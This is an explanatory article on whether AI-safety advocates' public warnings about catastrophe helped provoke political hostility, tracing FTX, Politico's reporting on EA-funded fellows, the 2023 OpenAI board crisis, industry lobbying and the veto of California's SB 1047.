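# The worry among AI safety advocates and effective altruists that alarm has provoked a political backlash

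## What the worry is, and how it arose before mid-2023

Many people who try to prevent a catastrophe from advanced AI have warned publicly that it could kill or disempower humanity. Some politicians, investors and newspapers now treat these advocates as a menace, and a good number of the advocates suspect that their own warnings are to blame. This worry became urgent in September 2026, when the Trump administration turned on them. But people in the field were already arguing about whether public alarm would backfire before the public was very alarmed.

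### The movement and its money

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, advocates, funders and policy groups that work to prevent catastrophic harm from advanced AI. Much of its money and many of its staff come from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good. EA took shape in the late 2000s. Its classic cause is malaria, because donors who want to save the most lives per dollar can buy bed nets, which cost very little and may prevent a child's death.

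The movement's interest in AI had a different origin. It also drew on the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom's work on threats to humanity and on early research at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, according to MIT Technology Review's *Inside effective altruism*. Longtermism grew out of this work. It is the view that the trillions of people who may live in the future have so strong a claim on us that preventing human extinction outranks most present needs. Longtermists therefore prioritize existential risks, meaning risks of extinction or of an equally permanent catastrophe, and many rank AI first. By 2022 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which took the name Coefficient Giving in 2025, had directed $260 million to risks from advanced AI. Most of its money comes from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

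The ties also extend to AI companies. According to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was a key figure in EA's early days, though he now keeps his distance from it. His sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, is married to Holden Karnofsky, a leading EA proponent who also works there. Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, objects to equating EA with AI safety, and points out that global health and development has for years received much more of the movement's money. He is right about EA, but AI safety's dependence on EA is harder to dismiss, and it means that whatever damages EA is likely to damage AI safety too.

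### What exactly people are worried about

The worry bundles together three claims, and a person can accept one of them without the others:

- Hostility to AI safety has grown.
- Alarm caused that growth, rather than business interests, scandals or party strategy.
- The hostility has set back safety policy.

The claim about causes is hard to establish. A company that expects a safety law to cost it money will fight the law whether its supporters talk about extinction or paperwork, so a rise in hostility is weak evidence that alarm caused it. Better evidence would be opponents who object to the warnings themselves, or who showed no interest in the subject until the warnings reached them. The claim about policy needs separate evidence, because loud insults can leave votes unchanged and a bill can fail for reasons unrelated to how anyone feels about its sponsors.

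"Backlash" can also refer to different things here. Some people are hostile to AI itself because they fear for their jobs, dislike deepfakes or find talking machines eerie, and their hostility tends to raise support for regulation. Hostility to AI safety advocates, from people who think them mistaken, self-serving or dangerous, reduces that support. Only hostility to the advocates and their policies counts towards the worry. Neighbours protesting against a data centre are not evidence for it, and may even show that the advocates have more potential allies than they think. Some effective altruists expected a backlash against AI and hoped for it, because if the public came to see reckless AI research as shameful, stigma might slow the field where governments would not. Others thought any such feeling would soon become associated with one political party, and that "AI safety" might itself become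 a term of abuse.

### The case for keeping quiet

For most of its history the movement did little to stir up the public. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* says it played what activists call an inside game. Its members took jobs on safety teams at the leading AI companies, in government offices where they could influence legislation, and at think tanks. Newcomers kept wondering why, if these people really believed that AI might kill everyone, they were not loudly warning the public.

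People who had spent years on AI risk had two reasons to be wary of a mass movement. The first was that a crowd can demand that AI stop, or that somebody punish the technology companies, but it is hard to direct towards a precise policy, and they thought only rather precise policies would help. A crude victory might do nothing, or do harm. The second was polarisation, the sorting of views on an issue along party lines. Once one party takes up a cause, supporters of the other have a reason to oppose it that has nothing to do with its merits, and sane discussion becomes much harder. The usual example was American climate policy.

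Some AI safety advocates also feared losing friends among AI researchers. In December 2022 Katja Grace, who runs the research project AI Impacts, wrote in *Let's think about slowing down AI* that the people around her who feared extinction from AI had for years dismissed the idea of slowing the technology down, to the point where the subject was close to taboo. One reason they gave was that pushing for slower progress would betray the researchers who build AI systems, many of whom were on good terms with the safety community, and whose goodwill might decide whether the companies took safety seriously. She quotes the safety researcher Steven Byrnes, who expected an attempt at regulation to fail and to leave AI researchers seeing safety people as "their enemies, morons, weirdos, Luddites, whatever". This is close to the later worry about backlash, except that Byrnes feared the anger of AI researchers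 rather than that of the White House.

Grace thought the reasoning confused. Most AI researchers do not want to destroy the world either, and the median researcher in surveys put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 5 to 10%, so a call for caution also serves many of them. She argued that describing such a call as a betrayal lets the reckless side define cooperation. If the real concern is that powerful people may retaliate, people should say so and check whether that prediction is right. She also thought the public could be persuaded. She remembered no trouble discussing the danger with taxi drivers, a make-up artist and her own therapist, and suspected that most people had never heard the arguments. Her list of ways to slow AI down includes going on television, writing opinion pieces and stigmatising risky work.

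Others added that if advocates stayed silent, the public would learn about AI from the companies that sell it. People would still form a movement when AI began to frighten them, but without those who understood the problem best.

Grace's conversations are weak evidence, as she would probably admit. They suggest that strangers will listen, but they don't show that a country can take up the issue without splitting over it. Americans heard plenty about climate change and still split over it. But the cautious side had no better evidence. Nobody had yet tried a mass campaign about extinction from AI, so both sides were reasoning from analogy.

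### Carrick Flynn's campaign

EA's first experiment in electoral politics went badly, and it had almost nothing to do with AI. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, who had worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, ran for the Democratic nomination in Oregon's new 6th congressional district. He campaigned mainly on preventing pandemics. Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and then EA's most famous donor, had set up a super PAC, a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It spent about $11 million supporting Flynn. *Choosing causes re Flynn for Oregon* estimates that individual effective altruists gave his campaign roughly another $900,000. Flynn finished second of nine candidates with about 19% of the vote, and Andrea Salinas won with 38%.

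Oregonians found plenty to dislike about Flynn. He had voted in two of the past 30 elections, few local people had met him, and his advertisements were everywhere. One voter called him "Mr. Creepy Funds". EA's own analysts were interested in what his rivals had not used against him. Flynn had co-founded a research group on AI governance and had written about superintelligent AI with Bostrom. Yet Daniel Eth (2022) pointed out in *Some potential lessons from Carrick's Congressional bid* that the attacks concentrated on crypto money, inexperience and his thin ties to the state. Eth concluded that a link to crypto hurts a Democratic candidate and a link to EA hardly matters.

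A local Democratic organiser who answered him was less interested in labels, and wrote that voters could not work out who Flynn was or what he had done, and that the records listed fewer than ten Oregonians outside his family as donors to his campaign, against more than 750 for Salinas. Within EA, *EA shouldn't try to exercise direct political power*, a post from that July, criticised effective altruists for moving a great deal of money without a basic public analysis of the race or of what a new congressman could do for the federal pandemic budget.

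One primary cannot settle much, and Flynn's rivals already had an easy line of attack, so they had no need to look for a more unusual one. Still, the episode bears on what causes backlash, because money and unfamiliarity provoked real hostility to an EA-backed political project even though Flynn had not been alarming people about AI.

### The collapse of FTX

Six months after the primary, Bankman-Fried lost the fortune behind it. He said he had built FTX to give nearly all of his wealth away, and he had become one of the largest prospective donors to longtermist causes. His FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments by June 2022. AI was one of its stated areas. The fund supported, for instance, a group doing legal research on AI and biosecurity, and a Cornell University academic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the ends people intend. FTX filed for bankruptcy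 on 11 November 2022. The fund closed, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

The damage was worst among effective altruists themselves. In December 2022 Rethink Priorities, a research group close to the movement, surveyed 1,312 of them about the crisis. Their average satisfaction with the EA community had dropped by about half a point on a ten-point scale. 31% had lost substantial trust in EA's leaders or public figures, and 38% said they were less likely to associate themselves with EA in public. Fewer, 25%, had new concerns about EA's principles. *Updates on community health survey results*, the group's report on a follow-up survey, found that trust in the main EA organisations had fallen slightly further and that 46% of respondents wanted the community to change more than it had.

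After FTX collapsed, people's behaviour towards EA changed more than their opinions of it. *How has FTX's collapse impacted EA?* (2023) collects the movement's public statistics for the following ten months. New pledges to Giving What We Can, whose members promise to donate part of their income, were about 70% lower than the year before. EA's newsletter had been gaining about 290 subscribers a month and began to lose about 150 a month. Some of the decline may reflect the loss of FTX's money for outreach more than disgust, and the career-advice charity 80,000 Hours saw little effect on its own numbers. But the timing of the decline is hard to explain without FTX's collapse.

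The general public barely noticed EA's connection to FTX. *How has FTX's collapse affected public perception of EA?* (West et al., 2023) gathered surveys from the months around the bankruptcy. Only 13 of 233 university students who had come across EA mentioned FTX or its founder, and only about 1% of American adults who knew of EA mentioned FTX. Few people had an opinion of EA that FTX could damage. When Rethink Priorities surveyed about 5,600 American adults in early 2025, 12% claimed to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. After checking whether people could explain effective altruism, the researchers put real awareness at 1 to 2%. Some 65 to 70% of that group thought well of EA, though those who also knew of FTX rated EA clearly lower.

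National surveys are a poor guide to opinion in Washington, where a few hundred people can decide what happens to a bill. Ben West and colleagues had heard that people who work in policy were unusually spooked by FTX. They found this plausible, although West guessed that effective altruists in policy overestimate how closely outsiders follow EA's troubles. Neither view was backed by numbers, though people in policy are the group that matters for the claim about policy.

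The FTX fraud harmed EA, but that harm is no evidence that alarm about AI backfires. Bankman-Fried's crimes would have disgraced his favourite charities even if they had only ever bought bed nets. The scandal does make later hostility to AI safety harder to interpret. The movement's loudest warnings began about four months afterwards, while its best-known donor was awaiting trial, so anyone who turned against AI safety in 2023 had at least two possible reasons.

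### Alarm goes public

Those warnings came within about ten weeks of each other. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risks, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio were among the first thousand or so signatories. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, did not sign because he thought the letter understated the danger. A week later he called in *Time* for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs, and wrote that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike.

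At the end of May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed it.

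## 2023 to spring 2024: Politico's reporting and the OpenAI board crisis

On 13 October 2023, less than five months after that statement, Brendan Bordelon, who covers technology lobbying for Politico, published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an article about who was paying for AI advice there. More articles followed that winter, and together they gave the movement's opponents most of the facts they have used against it since.

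### The money and the fellows

Bordelon wrote mainly about the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a young non-profit that trains people with technical backgrounds and helps them find posts in government and think tanks. The posts last one or two years, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy, and most of the fellows know about AI or biotechnology. A 1970 law lets non-profits pay the salaries of people who work in government this way. Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for the first group of fellows.

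By the autumn of 2023, Horizon had a fellow with each of Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, whom the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, had put in charge of AI legislation. A fourth fellow had come straight from OpenAI to work for Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to require companies to get a licence before building advanced AI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and on two congressional committees important for AI regulation.

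Open Philanthropy also funded research at think tanks. It gave RAND, one of the most influential in Washington, $5.5 million in April 2023 to study risks from advanced AI and $10 million in May for biosecurity. RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, had long-standing ties to EA and could spend both grants as he saw fit. That April, RAND scientist Jeff Alstott emailed a licensing proposal to members of another philanthropic network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staff from both parties and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND's spokesman explained that the proposal was not yet final.

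Neither Horizon nor Open Philanthropy denied the payments or the placements. The argument was over what the money bought. Tim Stretton, of the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, said the AI industry was putting its own people into Congress to write the laws on AI. His criticism treated Open Philanthropy as part of the industry. There were grounds for this, because Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, one of its senior staff sat on Anthropic's board, and Moskovitz had invested early in Anthropic. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, thought licensing would entrench the few companies able to comply with it.

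Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the programme had no policy goals, did not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risk and did not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, called the idea that Open Philanthropy sought financial gain "misguided". He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare start-ups, whose systems are less dangerous. RAND said its guidelines stopped any funder from influencing its conclusions.

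The evidence that fellows controlled policy is thin. Young's office said its fellow worked on biosecurity and had little to do with AI, and an aide on the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act. Blumenthal's office would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, had publicly opposed licensing in June, which is some evidence against the theory of a plot to benefit AI companies, though Sam Altman of OpenAI had urged licensing.

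Horizon's defence also had weaknesses. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy had invited candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but added that it valued ideological diversity. Zwetsloot said Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy but would not say how much of its money still came from there. Tax filings collected on Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* page list $11.8 million in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna.

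RAND's influence is much better documented. In mid-December Bordelon reported that its staff had supplied substantial draft text for President Biden's executive order on AI, which required developers of powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. RAND's spokesperson described this as initial recommendations. But the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reported that Matheny told an internal meeting, shortly before the order came out, that RAND's analyses had informed "a key executive action". So an organisation with Open Philanthropy money helped write federal policy, but nobody has produced evidence that Open Philanthropy told it what to write.

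### "An epic infiltration"

Bordelon's least flattering article, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, appeared on 30 December. In it, a biosecurity researcher who withheld their name for fear of offending EA-linked funders called the movement's arrival in Washington "an epic infiltration". Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called EA a cult. The article also described the group house where young effective altruists lived and a fondness for polyamory.

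Apart from the gossip, the critics had a serious complaint, which Raji and others had already made in October. They said talk of extinction was crowding out discussion of the harm that AI does now. Congress spends little time on technology, and they wanted it to spend that time on biased facial recognition, privacy, copyright and misinformation. Representative Valerie Foushee had called existential risks "distractions pulled from the world of science fiction". Representative Ted Lieu wondered why the groups that lobbied him about catastrophe so rarely asked him to regulate facial recognition. Roel Dobbe, a safety researcher at Delft University of Technology, had stopped describing his work as AI safety because he thought the term was tainted.

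Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered that focusing on catastrophic risks did not mean dismissing other research. He said people had also derided Open Philanthropy's work on pandemics as speculative until COVID arrived. He accepted that experts disagreed about AI and wanted the arguments weighed. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation and an ally of EA, thought Washington could work on both kinds of risk. He said that people who accused the movement of trying to distract lawmakers were "full of it".

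These critics are better evidence for the worry than most, because they objected to the warnings themselves. Some also had a professional interest in where attention and grants went. Connell said her superiors at a Johns Hopkins centre had pressed staff to frame their work as addressing catastrophic risks to win Open Philanthropy's money, which the centre disputed. But most of the critics wanted more regulation of AI, so alarm was driving away the movement's potential allies rather than creating a lobby for unregulated AI.

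The warnings also won over some senators. Mitt Romney, a Republican, said that testimony from Alstott and others had "underscored the fright that exists in my soul". Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, was worried too, and Rounds told reporters that AI-assisted biological war kept him up at night. Another of Bordelon's anonymous researchers thought that scary hyperbole could impress a policymaker for two meetings, but that the policymaker would then forget about the subject unless someone proposed something to do about it.

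On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, some readers thought Politico had acted in bad faith and held EA's critics to a lower standard than its defenders. Others found the complaint about conflicts of interest reasonable. One said that effective altruists had written thousands of posts for each other about the dangers of AI, but hardly any that an outsider could follow.

### How opponents used the reporting

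Other outlets made the story fit their own politics. Fortune (2023) wrote that Open Philanthropy was "covertly wielding influence", although Horizon listed its fellows on its website. *"Effective Altruism" Network Infiltrates Congress, Federal Agencies* (Naked Capitalism, 2023) described the network as a scheme to protect the profits of Silicon Valley's incumbents and investors, and Horizon as a way to disguise it. The conservative Daily Caller News Foundation introduced Open Philanthropy as a "left-wing billionaire-backed" organisation. Critics of corporate power and critics of the left could both use Bordelon's facts without taking a position on whether AI might kill anyone.

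The charge that AI safety serves incumbents was older than the series. Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was already making it in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described his analogy with Prohibition, in which sincere reformers supplied the moral case and bootleggers took the profits. He said big AI companies wanted "a government-protected cartel", with rules that only a firm with fleets of lawyers could meet. On this view, AI safety is astroturf, a campaign that looks like public concern but serves corporate interests, even if many of its members are sincere. Andreessen spoke about six weeks after the extinction statement, which three heads of leading AI companies had signed, so alarm may well have provoked him. His firm also invests in start-ups, which gave him a commercial reason to oppose the rules.

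Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took the reporting furthest. In a letter to Matheny, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) released that September, he cited Bordelon repeatedly and demanded records of RAND's part in the executive order. Cruz wrongly called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm of these AI companies"; its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. He presented the order as a sequel to what he saw as the administration's censorship of social media, and objected to "woke" safety standards. In other letters that year he argued that AI fellows in federal agencies might be serving their organisations' funders instead of the public. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy*, a generally hostile account, concedes that officials' ties to a think tank do not prove that its donors dictated their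 opinions.

Cruz was attacking a Democratic president's order two months before an election. His anger had little to do with the risk of human extinction from AI, and he knew from Politico's reporting which organisations to name.

### The OpenAI board crisis

The most damaging episode of these months came between Bordelon's October and December articles. On Friday 17 November 2023, the board of the non-profit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman as chief executive. In its announcement, OpenAI (2023) explained that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples then or in the following days.

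Four directors removed Altman: Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, who runs the website Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Toner and McCauley had deep ties to EA, and both worked for institutions that Bordelon had written about a month earlier. Toner's centre depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy for funding, and McCauley had a post at RAND. D'Angelo's links to EA were slight. *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, a reply to critics published that week, counted 87 mentions of Toner on the EA Forum, 24 of McCauley and none of D'Angelo.

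Hundreds of employees threatened to resign unless Altman returned (Fortune, 2024). Sutskever said he regretted his part and signed the employees' letter. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats.

By then many people were already blaming effective altruism (EA) for the crisis. Roberts (2023), in *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism*, compared it to FTX and quoted Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, on an "EA, decel, AI safety coup" ("decel" is an insult for people who want to slow technology down). A commentator in the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* suggested that the real story was the directors' fears about AI safety, and traced those fears to EA. The day after Altman's return was agreed, Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI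 company Cohere, wrote to his staff about EA's "self righteousness", according to BNN Bloomberg (2023).

Semafor, a news site, reported that the AI industry was turning against EA, and its journalists mocked effective altruists as better on message boards than in boardrooms. Even Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who has given millions to EA-linked causes, told Semafor that the board crisis showed how fragile voluntary, EA-motivated governance schemes were, and that the world should not rely on them.

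No evidence appeared of a coup driven by fear of AI. In December OpenAI's new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. The firm attributed Altman's removal to a breakdown of trust between him and the old board. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, the old board had not acted out of concern about product safety or security, the speed of the company's work, or its finances. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers but hastily, without warning key stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond, and that his conduct had not required his removal. O'Brien and Hadero reported that Bret Taylor, the new chairman, said the old board had acted in good faith.

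OpenAI released only a summary, and a company selling AI would rather have a dispute about trust than about dangerous products. Still, the finding that the dispute was about trust matches what the former directors said on the day they fired the chief executive. They may have cared so much about candour because they thought the technology was dangerous, and a board cannot oversee a risky company if its chief executive misleads it. But that is a different motive from firing him to stop the development of an AI system.

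### What effective altruists made of it

Some people on the EA Forum feared the affair had done lasting damage. One regretted that it had divided the AI safety community from OpenAI's staff, and to some extent from Silicon Valley as a whole, but thought the directors had at least been on the right side, since a chief executive should not control the board that oversees him. Another member replied that good intentions did not excuse such poor governance, and expected the move to backfire, with bad publicity for AI safety, a less cautious board and a stronger Altman.

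In Salter's *Sam Altman / Open AI Discussion Thread* (2023), the computer scientist Wei Dai wrote on 2 December that the blame lay partly in EA's earlier attempt to "play politics" with Altman. He said EA had lent Altman money and credibility in return for a board seat without good reason to trust him, had mostly refrained from criticising him, and had then fired him without warning. Dai was unsure whether EA should learn to play politics better or do it less and stick to principle.

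The pseudonymous writer gwern thought Dai overestimated what the directors could have done. Altman had co-founded OpenAI, designed its structure and voted for every member of the board, so the directors had only ever held power he had chosen to give them. gwern thought Altman had been sincere in giving them that power, then changed his mind once the company became enormously valuable. gwern also doubted that "EA" accurately described the four directors.

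Others thought the board's worst mistake was its silence. The employees' letter complained that the board would not explain itself, and one forum member who had spoken to a couple of the employees believed they really didn't know the board's reasons. Without an explanation, people guessed, and the public warnings and the directors' EA ties had by then made "they panicked about AI" an easy guess. So alarm probably helped turn a dispute over trust into a scandal about AI safety, even though it does not seem to have caused the firing. Alarm was also not the only thing working against EA, since Dai noted that people inside OpenAI had discussed distancing the company from EA after FTX, well before the board acted.

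The ill feeling among AI companies continued after that week. Early in 2024 Nick Frosst, another Cohere co-founder, told VentureBeat that large language models posed no existential threat and that EA hardly seemed to exist any more beyond its focus on AI. Yoav Shoham of AI21 Labs, a rival of OpenAI and Anthropic, saw both thoughtful concern and "less grounded fear-mongering" in the movement. Both men sell AI, but they were clearly objecting to the warnings.

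### The lobbyists gain ground

In December Bordelon had attributed the movement's success partly to a near-absence of organised opposition. By May 2024 Politico was reporting on a loose opposing lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with help from the chipmaker Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller AI companies and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. Its lobbyists told Congress that AI was more a business opportunity than an existential danger, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China.

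Some lawmakers had become calmer. In 2023, Lieu had said he was "freaked out" by the most advanced systems and called for regulation. Now he co-chaired the House AI Task Force and was unconvinced that Congress needed to crack down on those systems. He said being scared was not enough to legislate on: "I would need to know what is the threat or the harm". Jay Obernolte, the Republican who chaired the task force, had spent months talking to IBM and its allies. He called licensing "the wrong path" and said his colleagues had grown more realistic and no longer expected "an army of evil robots" to take over the world.

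The article is better evidence of lobbying than of backlash against alarm. The companies had money at stake and approached the lawmakers directly, and the lawmakers' language became more like theirs. The two causes overlap, because people alarmed about AI proposed some policies, such as limits on open-source AI, that threatened IBM and Meta in particular. IBM's head of government affairs had said in November that open-source developers were "furious" and believed there was "a cabal to kill open-source AI".

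Lieu's skepticism is harder to explain by lobbying alone. He had already sounded doubtful in November 2023, when a campaigner from the Future of Life Institute cornered him at a film screening and asked him to restrict open-source models. Yet in April 2023 he had introduced a bill to stop AI from launching nuclear weapons on its own. He was willing to legislate against a catastrophe if someone could tell him how it would happen. One EA Forum reader drew much the same lesson from the May article. The reader was appalled to watch lobbyists undo careful work, but wrote that safety advocates had not been clear or convincing enough and needed to discuss the risks without being alarmist or vague.

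## 2024 to mid-2025: the veto of SB 1047 and the dispute over strategy

In *To make artificial intelligence safer, use it more* (The Irish Times, 2024), the economist Tyler Cowen wrote that people would remember May 2024 as the month when "the AI safety movement died". He thought the movement had peaked with the pause letter of March 2023, which did not bring about a pause. Since then, Schumer's Senate working group had published a roadmap that favoured spending on AI and keeping ahead of China, and the big companies had released better products. Stock markets had also hit new highs, which Cowen thought unlikely if the end of the world were near.

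Cowen was describing indifference more than hostility, and others read the same events differently. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, Max Tegmark (2024) applauded the senators for a step towards "tangible legislation", though his Future of Life Institute had organised the pause letter. A commenter on *A fight between 'Big Tech' and 'Silicon Valley'* suggested that what had died was the hope that AI companies would restrain themselves. Cowen saw one large obstacle left, the hundreds of AI bills pending in state legislatures, and singled out one in California, where the legislature passed SB 1047 three months later.

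### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill, which grew out of the movement's efforts to persuade policymakers directly. In *SB 1047 our side of the story*, the blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill, recounts that Wiener had attended discussion evenings on AI and that an acquaintance of Alexander's had explained the danger to Wiener in person. Three groups sponsored the bill: the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had released the extinction statement; Encode Justice, a youth organisation; and a progressive economic group, which mainly wanted a public computing cluster for researchers and got it written into the bill.

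*Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), as the legislature passed it, covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million to train, as well as models made by retraining one of these for more than $10 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write and publish a safety protocol. Before releasing it, the developer had to test whether it could cause "critical harm", and could not release it if the risk was unreasonable. Critical harm meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also included mass casualties or $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on infrastructure or from crimes that an AI system committed with little human oversight, and other harms of similar gravity.

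Developers would also have had to hire outside auditors every year from 2026 and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The bill would have protected whistleblowers, created a state Board of Frontier Models, and made data centres check the identity of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. In its findings, the legislature mentioned weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks but not human extinction.

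The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton backed the bill, as did Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, who had both signed the pause letter. Anthropic called it good on balance after Wiener had softened it. *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* lists more than 180 artists, mostly from Hollywood, and the National Organization for Women among its other supporters. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, along with many AI researchers and several California Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi. Three of the biggest AI companies were therefore on Andreessen's side, which fits poorly with his theory that safety rules benefit big AI companies.

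### The case against the bill

Some opponents of SB 1047 attacked the people behind it. In *The Forces Behind Scott Wiener's Steadfast Defense of SB 1047*, the policy writer Dean Ball blamed Wiener's defense of the bill on the influence of effective altruists. He wrote that "doomers", a hostile label for people who expect AI to cause a catastrophe, had led almost all the early groups working on AI policy. The Center for AI Safety had received nearly $10 million from Open Philanthropy, and Ball thought it had practically written the bill. Brian Chau, who ran the advocacy group Alliance for the Future, described a movement with hundreds of millions of dollars and a "doomsday prediction". He named Bankman-Fried, by then in prison, first among its billionaire backers.

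They also had objections to the bill itself. The most serious objection was about open models, which anyone can download and modify. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, said the shutdown rule would devastate open-source AI, because developers cannot switch off copies on other people's computers. She was wrong about the final text, which required developers to shut down only the copies they controlled. But the bill would also have required them to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose unreasonable risks. A company cannot do much to control how others modify a model it has published, so a cautious one might have stopped publishing its models.

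Opponents also warned that the bill would hurt start-ups. Start-ups that stayed below the bill's spending thresholds for training and retraining would have had no duties as developers, but many build their products on other companies' open models and could have lost access to new ones. Ball objected that developers would be liable for crimes other people committed with their models. Supporters thought developers were best placed to prevent such crimes, and the bill required only reasonable care. The start-up investor Y Combinator said developers could go to jail for failing to foresee misuse, which Wiener called "categorically false".

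Zoe Lofgren, a Democratic congresswoman from Silicon Valley, came closest to rejecting the warnings themselves. According to Communications of the ACM's *California's AI Act Vetoed*, she told Governor Gavin Newsom that AI laws should address demonstrated harms such as deepfakes and discrimination rather than hypothetical ones. She also thought the science of AI safety was not developed enough to support the bill's technical requirements.

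### Newsom's reasons

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) he made three main criticisms. The bill regulated only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. It would hold large models to strict standards even for trivial uses, whether or not they handled sensitive data or critical decisions. It was also not based on enough empirical evidence about what AI systems can do and where they are heading. He added that the bill might hold back innovation, and noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies.

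He did not mention effective altruism, doomers or Open Philanthropy. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve. He thought the state might well have to act without Congress.

Supporters of the bill did not believe Newsom. Zvi Mowshowitz, who had written about the bill at length, pointed out in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047* that Newsom had worried aloud that month about a "chilling effect" on the industry, yet was now complaining that the bill left small models alone. The bill exempted those models to protect small companies. Nobody thinks Newsom would have signed a version that covered more companies. Even Ball, who defended the veto and believed that Newsom sincerely wanted to regulate AI, suspected him of announcing the veto during a San Francisco 49ers game so that fewer people would notice.

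### What sank it

If Newsom's stated reasons were partly a pretext, the real ones could have been hostility to the alarmists or pressure from the industry. In their post-mortems, the bill's supporters mostly blamed the industry. According to Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires*, Andreessen Horowitz hired Jason Kinney, a confidant of the governor, as a lobbyist. Ron Conway, a Democratic donor with stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral, also reportedly lobbied hard against the bill. Alexander says Conway had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall vote in 2021. Mowshowitz thought Newsom's presidential ambitions might have mattered too. Politicians do listen to donors, but none of these writers knew what Conway or Kinney had told the governor, so they were inferring influence from access.

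A poll of Californians found majority support for the bill, which is hard to describe as a backlash. The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, wrote the poll with Ball so that both sides would accept the wording. It found 62% in support and 25% opposed, with majorities among Democrats (68%), independents (58%) and Republicans (53%). Ball said that voters' preferences did not settle whether the bill was good. Mowshowitz conceded that most voters had hardly thought about the issue, and a governor can easily ignore such shallow support.

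Chau argued instead that lawmakers had heard mainly from groups like the Center for AI Safety until SB 1047 gave researchers and companies a reason to speak to them too. Once they did, he thought, politicians became more optimistic about AI. If so, the opposition was partly a response to the movement, because people who had ignored its warnings mobilised when a bill based on them was about to become law. But they would probably have mobilised against a bill that imposed the same duties even if it had been written in optimistic terms.

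Alexander tried to measure what the industry had at stake. On the first trading day after the veto, Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about 0.5% on average, much like the Nasdaq as a whole. Bettors had given the bill a 33% chance of becoming law the day before, so if investors had thought it would badly damage these companies, its defeat should have lifted their shares noticeably. This suggests that opponents exaggerated the cost, and it leaves open the possibility that dislike of the movement was one of their motives. The test is weak evidence about Andreessen Horowitz, because most of its start-ups are not publicly traded.

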